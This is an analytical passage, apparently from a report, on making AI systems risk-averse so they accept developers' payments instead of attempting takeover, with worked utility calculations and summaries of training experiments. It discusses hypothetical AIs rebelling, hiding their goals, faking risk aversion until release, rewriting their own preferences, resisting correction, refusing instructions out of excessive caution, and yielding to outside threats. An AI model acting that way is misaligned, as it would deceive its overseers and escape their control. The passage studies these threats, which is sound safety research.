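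Now add a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful takeover would prevent. Rebelling has a 50 percent chance of success, so it lowers the risk of catastrophe to 10 percent, while cooperating leaves it at 20 percent. Rebelling looks like the more cautious choice. But if the AI cooperates, it has a 51 percent chance of receiving $394, which it can spend on making the catastrophe less severe:

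| Outcome | Rebel | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no payment | 10% | 9.8% |
| Catastrophe, with payment | 0% | 10.2% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 80% |

The AI still cooperates. Under exponential utility, raising the score by 394 divides the harm by about 51, even from a starting point of 2,000 red paperclips. The 10.2 percent chance of a softened catastrophe therefore counts like about a 0.198 percent chance of a full one. Adding this to the 9.8 percent chance of a full catastrophe gives 9.998 percent, just below the 10 percent chance if it rebels.

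This calculation holds only if the AI can receive and spend its payment when the catastrophe happens, and if money is as useful then as at any other time. If the catastrophe made the payment worthless, cooperating would mean a 20 percent chance of the full harm, and the AI would rebel.

In *Risk Averse AIs*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of an AI that advises people on how to control a later, much more powerful AI. It can rebel, with a 50 percent chance of success, give honest advice, which people may reject, or tell them what they want to hear, collect $500, and let the later AI destroy everything. An AI that cares enough about the $500 not to rebel may also give the pleasing but useless advice to get it. Byrnes concludes that risk aversion doesn't help here, because honest advice beats rebelling only if people are more than 50 percent likely to accept it.

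Thornley replies that the AI should receive the $500 whether or not people accept its advice, as long as it follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious. It would receive a bonus later if people survived and approved of its work. Honest advice would then earn at least as much as useless advice, with a chance of the bonus as well.

In another comment, Thornley considers honest advice that still ends in catastrophe 99 percent of the time. Giving that advice is better for the AI than rebelling if it has at least a 49.5 percent chance of "banking" some gain first, that is, achieving a little of its goal in a way the catastrophe can't undo. Thornley thinks almost all goals allow this. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips existing in the year 3000 could try launching some into space. Banking would be harder for an AI whose main goal was to keep running indefinitely.

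### When the AI cares about welfare

Forethought concedes that risk aversion could be dangerous in an AI whose only final goal is human welfare. If people asked it to do something that would almost certainly make life much better but slightly raise the risk of a hellish future, it might refuse. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out small risks of worse fates. In that case, an AI with a benign goal would be taking a drastic step to make the outcome more certain, as we would expect if the argument for danger is right.

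Payment offers only partial protection. If q is the chance that the AI will be able to receive and spend its payment if a catastrophe happens, a large enough payment can persuade it to follow an instruction that multiplies the risk of catastrophe by up to about 1/(1 − q). That factor is 2 when q is 50 percent and 10 when q is 90 percent. But an instruction could raise a very small risk a thousandfold, and the AI would then obey only if q were above 99.9 percent.

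Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this form of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation. It is better suited to an AI that mainly wants to follow instructions and respect limits, because such an AI would regard a serious violation as a catastrophe.

### Reducing long-run variance

Cooperation may also be less safe than it looks. An AI that cares about the number of paperclips in the world would have to consider the long chain of effects that follows from accepting a payment. Small changes in where people are at a given moment affect which children are born, and those children grow up to buy different products and found different companies. This makes the eventual number of paperclips very uncertain. An AI that controlled the world could remove most of that uncertainty.

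Forethought tests how much this matters by adding the same kind of random noise to every outcome except a successful takeover, which yields exactly 1,000 extra paperclips. Without noise, the AI prefers to cooperate only if it gets enough money to buy 392.95 paperclips. With noise of any size, it needs enough for at most 393.18.

The premium is small because a failed rebellion leaves the AI exposed to the same noise. Under exponential utility, the noise multiplies the expected value of exp(−0.01w) by some factor M, where w is now the number of paperclips. The AI prefers the option with the lower expected value, so it cooperates if

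M × (0.49 + 0.51 exp(−0.01x)) < 0.5M + 0.5 exp(−10)

The last term comes from a successful takeover and is already close to zero. As M grows, the term matters even less and the inequality approaches the one for the original offer, so a larger prize makes the premium even smaller.

The conclusion depends on the noise being the same under cooperation as after a failed rebellion. If M were more than about 2 percent larger under cooperation, no offer with a 51 percent chance of payment would be enough. For noise that follows a bell curve, raising the standard deviation from 1,000 paperclips to 1,001 would raise M by about 10 percent. With a 90 percent chance of payment, an offer could still be enough if M were almost five times as large under cooperation. A difference in noise could also favour cooperation if a failed rebellion made the future less predictable.

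### When success is nearly certain

An AI with a salary worth $800 has a utility of 0.9997. Thornley points out in *Risk Averse AIs* that it would therefore attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97 percent. This assumes the salary is certain. If the AI thought it had a 90 percent chance of being paid, the threshold would be just under 90 percent.

Above the threshold, takeover is the most reliable way for the AI to get even a small amount of what it wants, so risk aversion makes takeover more attractive. Forethought accepts this for extremely powerful AIs. The hope is to make deals with less powerful ones first and use their work to align later ones.

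Critics in the discussion worry that risk aversion would only delay takeover attempts until they are more likely to succeed. One of them, Alex Mallen, would still prioritise giving AIs good goals, but sees the proposal as a potential backup if developers can't pause and misalignment seems very likely in AIs whose chance of taking over is below about 80 percent. Thornley also describes risk aversion as a failsafe, and argues that delay would be valuable because developers could pay AIs for safety research in the meantime.

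Wei Dai raises the different problem that the developer is itself a lasting danger to the AI. On any given day, the AI could lose everything because of an error or a change of policy. A single escape attempt might eventually look safer than many years of such risk. Thornley answers that this AI cares almost entirely about its next $400. At $10 a day, it would earn that in 40 days. A 1 percent annual risk of losing everything would come to about 0.1 percent over those 40 days, compared with about 40 percent over 50 years.

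This answer works if the AI spends its pay as it receives it. But an AI with $2,000 in savings would lose about 500 million times as much utility if its savings fell to zero as it would gain from its next $400. It would therefore care about the long-run safety of its savings, and Wei Dai's argument would apply to it. Developers could reduce this danger by encouraging AIs to spend their pay.

Rivals can also make cooperation dangerous for an AI. Another commenter argues that even a cautious AI may prefer to act first if other AIs are about to seize power. In the payment model, such a threat would lower the AI's estimate of its chance of receiving and using its pay.

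### Warnings and refused deals

Risk-averse AIs might also deprive people of useful warnings. Ryan, another participant in *Risk Averse AIs*, suggests that bolder AIs could be better for humanity if they attempted takeovers that were very unlikely to succeed. A failed attempt would be clearer evidence of danger than an AI's paid confession in a laboratory. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the same concern and was told that a paid disclosure with compelling evidence could have a similar effect without the damage.

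Thornley adds that AIs would attempt takeovers only if they had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1 percent, and that people could still dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction. Risk-averse AIs could provide reproducible evidence, because anyone with access could give an AI $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it spent the money on something else.

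Such a test would show the AI disobeys when it has money to spend, but an actual attempt to seize power would probably alarm more people. Ryan still thinks risk-averse AIs would be better overall than risk-neutral ones if developers could choose, though less confidently than Thornley.

Ryan also worries that cautious AIs with hidden goals might avoid every risk, including the risk of accepting a deal. Thornley replies that developers could offer $1,000 with few conditions. That might not be enough for an AI with exponential utility. Suppose the AI is certain it will keep a salary worth $800 if it stays silent. If it reveals its goals, it has a 99 percent chance of keeping the salary and receiving another $1,000, and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Silence has a utility of 0.9997 and disclosure has at most 0.99, so the AI stays silent however large the reward is.

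A risk-neutral AI would accept the same offer. The upper limit on utility that makes a risky takeover unattractive also makes risky honesty unattractive. Developers would have to make disclosure at least as safe for the AI as silence, for example by reliably protecting AIs that confess and being likely to catch those that don't.

### Threats from outsiders

Outsiders could also try to use a risk-averse AI to seize control for themselves. They would struggle to outbid its developers, because the example AI prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe. A threat might work better. Wei Dai imagines a foreign power threatening to destroy the AI unless it secretly helps that power take over the world.

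In Thornley's model, the AI decides whether to give in to a threat by comparing two ratios. The first is how many times more likely outsiders are to carry out the threat if the AI refuses than if it gives in. The second is how many times more likely the AI is to lose the means of limiting the damage if it gives in than if it refuses. Suppose outsiders carry out the threat 10 percent of the time if the AI refuses and 5 percent if it gives in, so the first ratio is 2. If the AI's pay fails to limit the damage 90 percent of the time when it gives in and 10 percent when it refuses, the second ratio is 9, and the AI refuses because 9 is greater than 2.

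Thornley expects developers to win most such contests because they can observe the AI more closely and have a record of keeping promises. But Wei Dai points out that if no payment could soften the threatened harm, the developers' ratio would be 1. The AI would then give in even to an unlikely threat, as long as doing so made the harm less likely. Thornley suggests paying AIs to report threats, or even responding with counter-threats, but is unsure whether developers would find counter-threats ethically acceptable.

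### What carries over to learned returns

*Risk Averse AIs* distinguishes Forethought's proposal to make AIs averse to risk in the resources they control from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, where the agent is averse to risk in its return. The same calculations apply to the return if payment, failure and takeover all affect it, but the results depend heavily on the risk measure.

Suppose payment is 90 percent likely, and both non-payment and a failed takeover give a return of 0. The table shows the smallest offer that makes each agent cooperate, as a dollar amount or as a share of what a successful takeover would bring:

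| Chance of success | Exponential utility, β = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $81 | any amount | 56% of the prize |
| 75% | $179 | any amount | 83% |
| 85% | $289 | 50% of the prize | 94% |
| 95% | no offer | 150% | 106% |

CVaR at level 0.2 gives a takeover no value unless its chance of success exceeds 80 percent, so below that threshold even a tiny payment is enough to secure cooperation. Above it, the prize enters the worst fifth of outcomes. Because CVaR has no upper limit, the payment needed then jumps from almost nothing to a share of the prize. At the odds in Forethought's main example, the CVaR agent would be indifferent between rebelling and accepting any offer, because the worst fifth of outcomes would be zero either way.

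The reassuring result about long-run variance carries over even less well. Suppose a takeover has a 50 percent chance of success and brings no resources, but removes bell-curve noise from the agent's return. Payment is again 90 percent likely. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to rebel, so any payment is enough. The risk-averse agents need these offers:

| Objective | Noise of 1,000 | Noise of 10,000 |
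|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, β = 0.01 | $81 | $81 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | about $500 | about $5,000 |
| Mean − 0.005 × variance | no offer | no offer |

The noise figures are standard deviations. Under exponential utility, the offer the agent requires to cooperate hardly depends on the noise, as Forethought found. The offer the CVaR agent requires rises in proportion to the noise. An agent with a variance penalty rebels whatever the offer, because a 50 percent chance of success halves the variance. When the standard deviation is 1,000, rebelling scores −2,500, while cooperating scores at most −4,550. The argument that risk aversion makes an agent more dangerous therefore holds for this agent, even though it gains only certainty from control.

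Agents that learn return distributions also have no experience of takeovers, because nobody can safely let them try. A network would have to extrapolate to predict the returns from an attempt, and the earlier audit found large errors in predicted risk even in ordinary game states. Forethought's AI would instead reason about its odds, taking into account what it doesn't know, so its caution could cover situations it had never encountered. But this would require the risk aversion it learned from small gambles to extend to an attempt to take over the world.

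## Whether risk aversion survives reflection and further training

Risk aversion can keep an AI from seizing control only if the AI is still risk-averse when it gets the chance. Its caution could disappear in several ways:

- The AI examines its own preferences and finds a reason to change them.
- Developers train it further for some other purpose, and the training shifts its attitude to risk.
- It meets stakes far larger than any in its training, and its caution doesn't extend to them.

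The first of these is a problem of reflective stability. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the problem of designing safeguards that an AI would not disable if it could. It notes that such problems weren't obvious in the language models of the time but might appear in later ones.

### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent is willing to make one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will swap A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small fee to get A back. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses examples like this to defend the axioms of expected utility theory.

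Independence is the axiom that matters most for risk aversion. If an agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer a 20 percent chance of A to a 20 percent chance of B, as long as the other 80 percent is the same in both cases. Rank-dependent theories violate this axiom because they weight an outcome by how it ranks among the possible outcomes. The economist John Quiggin introduced these theories in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak later defended them as an account of rational choice. Distortion risk measures, including CVaR, are rank-dependent theories in which value is linear in money or reward.

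Suppose an agent that uses CVaR at level 0.2 holds a ticket that pays 20 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2. The ticket's CVaR is 4. A trader offers, for a fee of 1, to replace the 4 with the running gamble. The worst fifth of outcomes then consists of every case in which the agent gambles. The average payoff in those cases is 7, or 6 after the fee, so the agent accepts.

If the agent does have to gamble, it now values the gamble on its own at −5. The trader offers to change the gamble back into a sure 4 for another fee of 1, and the agent accepts again. It ends up with 2 instead of 4, or with 19 instead of 20 if it doesn't have to gamble.

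One reply is that an agent with foresight would predict the second trade and refuse the first. But a version of the gamble that it couldn't swap back scores 7 before fees, so the agent would pay up to 2 extra for that version to keep itself from making the second trade.

Another reply is that the agent can be resolute, picking the best plan at the start and carrying it out. A resolute agent pays 1 for the gamble and keeps it, and so does a static CVaR agent that sticks to its original threshold. Critics object that the agent must then act against the preference it has at the moment of choice. If it changes that preference instead, the original has not survived. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice.

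Nested CVaR avoids this particular pump because its plans are time-consistent, but a nested agent can, strangely, be willing to give up reward to avoid seeing intermediate results. In the earlier example of 100 coin tosses, a nested agent at level 0.5 would give up almost 46 heads' worth of reward to learn only the total at the end instead of seeing each toss.

The strength of these arguments is disputed. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* acknowledges that defending different versions of Independence requires different assumptions. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other axioms relatively uncontroversial but questions Independence. Moreover, an agent loses money only if someone offers it the right trades. Money pumps give a capable AI a possible reason to revise rank-dependent preferences, but they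 don't show that it would.

### Many gambles together

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1963) describes offering a colleague a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take 100 such bets. The series has an expected gain of $5,000, and the chance of losing money is less than one in 2,000.

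Samuelson proved that the colleague could not be maximising expected utility if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Whatever happened in the first 99 bets, he would be better off refusing the last one. The series of 100 is therefore worse than a series of 99, which by the same reasoning is worse than a series of 98, and so on down to no bets.

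The condition about wealth is essential. Samuelson warned in a footnote that someone who would accept the bet when richer might sensibly accept a long series of them. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) examined when this happens.

Rank-dependent agents can share the colleague's preferences even if they value money linearly. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, considers an agent that squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. The half chance of winning counts as a quarter, so the agent values a single bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 dollars and rejects it. It accepts any series of three or more bets, and values 100 bets at more than $4,000.

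Thoma turns this into an objection. Nearly every risky choice is one of many in a lifetime. If a resolute agent considers all these choices together, it will choose almost as a risk-neutral agent would, even though it is risk-averse about each gamble on its own. If it considers them separately, its behaviour depends on how it divides up its decisions, so the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

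The same thing happens with CVaR. At level 0.2, the agent refuses a single play of the running gamble, but twenty plays have a CVaR of about 81, compared with 80 for twenty safe actions. A hundred plays have a CVaR of about 570, compared with 400 for a hundred safe actions. An agent that applies static CVaR to a long episode would therefore prefer always gambling to never gambling, even though it knows all the odds and its risk measure has not changed.

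Wilkinson (2023) proves, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, that if one option has a higher mean than another, most risk-averse agents will prefer it given enough independent repetitions. The result covers rank-dependent agents with continuous weights, and expected-utility agents whose risk aversion steadily rises or falls with wealth. The same holds for an option offered only once, if a long enough series of other risky choices follows.

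But a risk-averse agent may need to face thousands of similar choices before it prefers the gamble. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 percent chance of curing 101 people. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured still prefers the sure cure at 2,540 repetitions, and one with a logarithmic utility needs 5,060 before it switches. For any fixed number of later choices, high enough stakes also keep the agent cautious. The long-run argument is thus strongest for everyday gambles and weakest for rare decisions with enormous stakes, such as whether to try to seize control.

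### Why exponential utility escapes

An agent with exponential utility never switches. If X₁ to Xₙ are the returns from n independent plays of the same gamble, then

E[exp(−β(X₁ + … + Xₙ))] = (E[exp(−βX)])ⁿ

Taking the logarithm and dividing by −β gives the certainty equivalent of the series, which is n times that of one play. At β = 0.1, the running gamble has a certainty equivalent of about −0.68, so 100 plays are worth about −68. The safe action is worth 4 per play, or 400 over 100 plays. An agent that prefers the safe action for one play therefore prefers it for any number of plays.

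Forethought gives this as a reason to expect exponential utility to be reflectively stable. Because exponential utility is a form of expected utility, it also satisfies Independence and is immune to the usual money pumps. Forethought adds that a similar argument about many copies fails too. Copies of a risk-averse AI might agree to act risk-neutrally if each preferred the overall result, but copies with exponential utility would not prefer it if their gambles were independent.

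This stability comes from giving enormous weight to very rare events. A hundred plays of the running gamble return more than 400 about 99.8 percent of the time. The agent refuses them mainly because of series with around 70 losses, whose probability is less than one in 10⁴⁰. If it judged the whole series from 1,000 simulated runs, it would never see one of these, and it would wrongly decide to gamble about nine times in ten. To get the right answer easily, it has to judge each gamble separately.

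Forethought acknowledges that real AIs can only approximate exponential utility, and that approximations may leave them open to these arguments. It thinks this is unlikely to make them abandon the preference, because changing preferences wouldn't remove their computational limits. This is a good reply to the claim that the ideal is unstable, but it is less reassuring about behaviour, since an AI could keep its preference and still take the gambles by miscalculating.

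### Binding or rewriting a later self

An agent whose preferences change predictably over time has a reason to limit its own later choices. Suppose, for example, that the rank-dependent agent has foresight but isn't resolute, and knows it will be offered exactly 100 of Samuelson's bets. It foresees that it will refuse the last bet, so it will also refuse the one before, and so on back to the first. Thoma points out that, before the first bet, this agent would pay more than $4,000 to force itself to take them all.

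An AI that could edit its own program could more easily rewrite its preference. By its own initial standard, a static CVaR agent would do best to fix its threshold b, count any return above b as b, and maximise the expected value of the result. It would then be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with no further reason to rewrite itself, but it would have locked in the uneven caution described earlier.

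In Samuelson's example and the ticket example, the earlier self wants the later self to take more risk. Reflection can therefore weaken caution even if the agent never decides that risk aversion is a mistake.

The same applies to an agent with exponential utility that discounts its return but keeps the same β at every step. It will refuse later gambles that it had planned to accept, so it has a reason to make its later self less risk-averse.

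### Caution in code and caution in the network

How further training affects an agent's caution depends on where the caution is. In IQN, a few lines of fixed code apply the risk measure to what the network has learned. In a language model, developers usually train a cautious disposition into the network itself, with no separate code to compute risk.

Further training can't change a risk measure written as fixed code, but a person can by altering a single number, as can an agent with permission to edit its own program. Training can still make the code ineffective by changing the predictions it uses. If the network's estimated probability of a loss in the running example's gamble fell from 0.1 to 0.03, CVaR at level 0.2 would rise from −5 to 5.5, and the agent would gamble even though its risk measure was unchanged.

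Models that take the desired level of caution as an input fall between these designs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can adjust to different risk levels when in use, including levels it wasn't trained on. An earlier method, RA-RLHF, trains a model for one fixed CVaR level. The adjustable model is more convenient, but whoever controls the input can turn its caution down without retraining it.

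Risk aversion that comes from a prompt is even easier to remove, because the prompt gives no protection once someone leaves it out. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents "constitutions" that describe a risk-averse character in the first person and specify exponential utility with β = 0.01 per dollar. Models readily followed these descriptions when they appeared in the prompt.

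The researchers therefore trained the character into the network. A model answered open-ended questions about risky decisions without being given the constitution. A frozen copy that was given the constitution then calculated how likely it would have been to produce each answer, and training moved the first model's probabilities towards those of the copy. The researchers used two sizes of Qwen and two of Gemma.

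The training worked much better on Gemma than on Qwen, and the trained Gemma models nearly matched the prompted ones. On all four models, descriptions of what the model is, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than procedures for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training mattered most, and Gemma changed little until it had trained on several million tokens (short pieces of text).

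A trained disposition persists when the prompt changes, but later training can shift it. Dhoot and colleagues' training, for example, had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer rewards that come sooner. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 percent fall in its appetite for risk, and the added caution persisted when prompts discouraged it. Training that rewards bold or profitable decisions could plausibly have the opposite effect.

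Forethought mentions an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles, and takes this as a sign that models learn risk aversion quickly. They may also lose it quickly with further training. Dhoot and colleagues did not test whether their models stayed cautious after later training on unrelated tasks, which would be the most direct test of whether risk aversion lasts.

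The AI's own motives could also affect the outcome of training. Forethought warns that an AI that already wants vast resources and understands that it is in training might pretend to be risk-averse until its release. Forethought hopes to prevent this by teaching risk aversion early, before the AI understands its situation or has long-term goals. It also thinks risk aversion is an easier target than obedience, because an AI with the wrong final goal could still be safe to deal with, and a formula can determine which gamble the AI should choose. An AI that had come to value its caution might resist training that would remove that caution, but it might also resist corrections.

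### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Developers can't afford to train an AI on real gambles for billions of dollars, and a capable AI may not believe that fake ones are real. Its caution therefore has to extend from the small gambles used in training to enormous ones.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, built a benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, to test this. They trained models only on gambles with prizes up to $100, then tested them on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. For the largest prizes, the prompts asked the model to treat the dollar figures as stand-ins for quantities of resources, because no economy contains that much money. The "Cooperate" option offered a higher chance of a modest payment, and "Rebel" offered a lower chance of a vast one.

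Researchers tried several ways of making the model Qwen3-8B cautious. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate worked risk-averse answers. Tie training does the same but includes questions in which two or more options are equally good. Direct preference optimisation trains it to favour the risk-averse answer in each pair. Activation steering instead adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal signals while it answers.

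| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The researchers found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen3 models, and in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above reasoning that was risk-neutral or too cautious in 99.6 percent of pairs. Scoring finished answers is easier than producing them, but a reward model this accurate could be useful in training.

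Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion does not yet generalise consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even the best models chose to rebel about 30 percent of the time. An AI that cooperated with probability 0.7 at each of ten independent opportunities to rebel would cooperate every time in only about 3 percent of cases. With probability 0.99 at each of a hundred opportunities, it would still have a 63 percent chance of rebelling at least once.

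The jump of 98 orders of magnitude may also be easier than it sounds. At β = 0.01, a gain of $1,000 already has a utility of 0.99995, so above that the size of the prize hardly matters, and the right answer is usually the option with the lower chance of a bad outcome. A model that learned this shortcut would do as well at 10⁷⁰ dollars as at $10,000, without having learned exponential utility.

Dhoot and colleagues tested whether models relied on the format of the questions. They hid the decision inside a larger task, made the model act through a software tool, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or removed the menu of options. Averaged over these tests, their best Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods. Without a menu, models trained on the benchmark often repeated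 their usual form of answer and put the whole budget into the gamble.

On Gemma, however, the older methods did as well as character training or better. After character training, the larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion. No method was best in every case. All the models chose between hypothetical gambles and had nothing real to gain by rebelling.

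In a discussion of Forethought's report, one co-author was unsure whether developers could make a superintelligent AI reliably risk-averse in situations far from its training, but thought the chances were somewhat better for earlier AIs. The report suggests training AIs on real lotteries, such as a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, and letting them spend their winnings. It also recommends varying the resources, probabilities and settings as widely as possible, and reserving some kinds of gamble for testing.

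### Whose attitude to risk?

Even if developers could give an agent any attitude to risk and make it last, they would have to decide which one. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems*, a summary of a series of reports, observes that most people are at least moderately risk-averse but differ considerably. An assistant that invests someone's savings or negotiates on their behalf could adopt that person's attitude. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) proposes a framework for adjusting models to different users in this way.

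The reports on risk alignment also consider people other than the user. A reckless user's agent could be reckless too, and other people might be harmed with no one to hold accountable, which the reports call a responsibility gap. Developers therefore have to consider their duties to society as well as to their customers, including whether their agents should be more cautious by default.

Forethought's proposal concerns the AI's attitude to its own resources, which could in principle differ from its attitude to a user's. The distinction matters because β = 0.01 would be absurd for most users. An assistant that applied it to a user's money would rather give up $500 for certain than take a gamble with a 99 percent chance of gaining $1 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000. Ouyang and colleagues likewise warn that the caution they measured can discourage worthwhile risks.

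So far, training has only partly separated a model's caution about its own resources from its caution on behalf of others. Zhang and colleagues found that caution about the model's own money carried over to some extent to a user's money and to lives saved. In Dhoot and colleagues' Gemma models, it carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to lives and to another person's money. A developer could let users set how cautious the agent is when acting for them and keep its caution about its own resources fixed, but this would work only if changing one did not affect the other.
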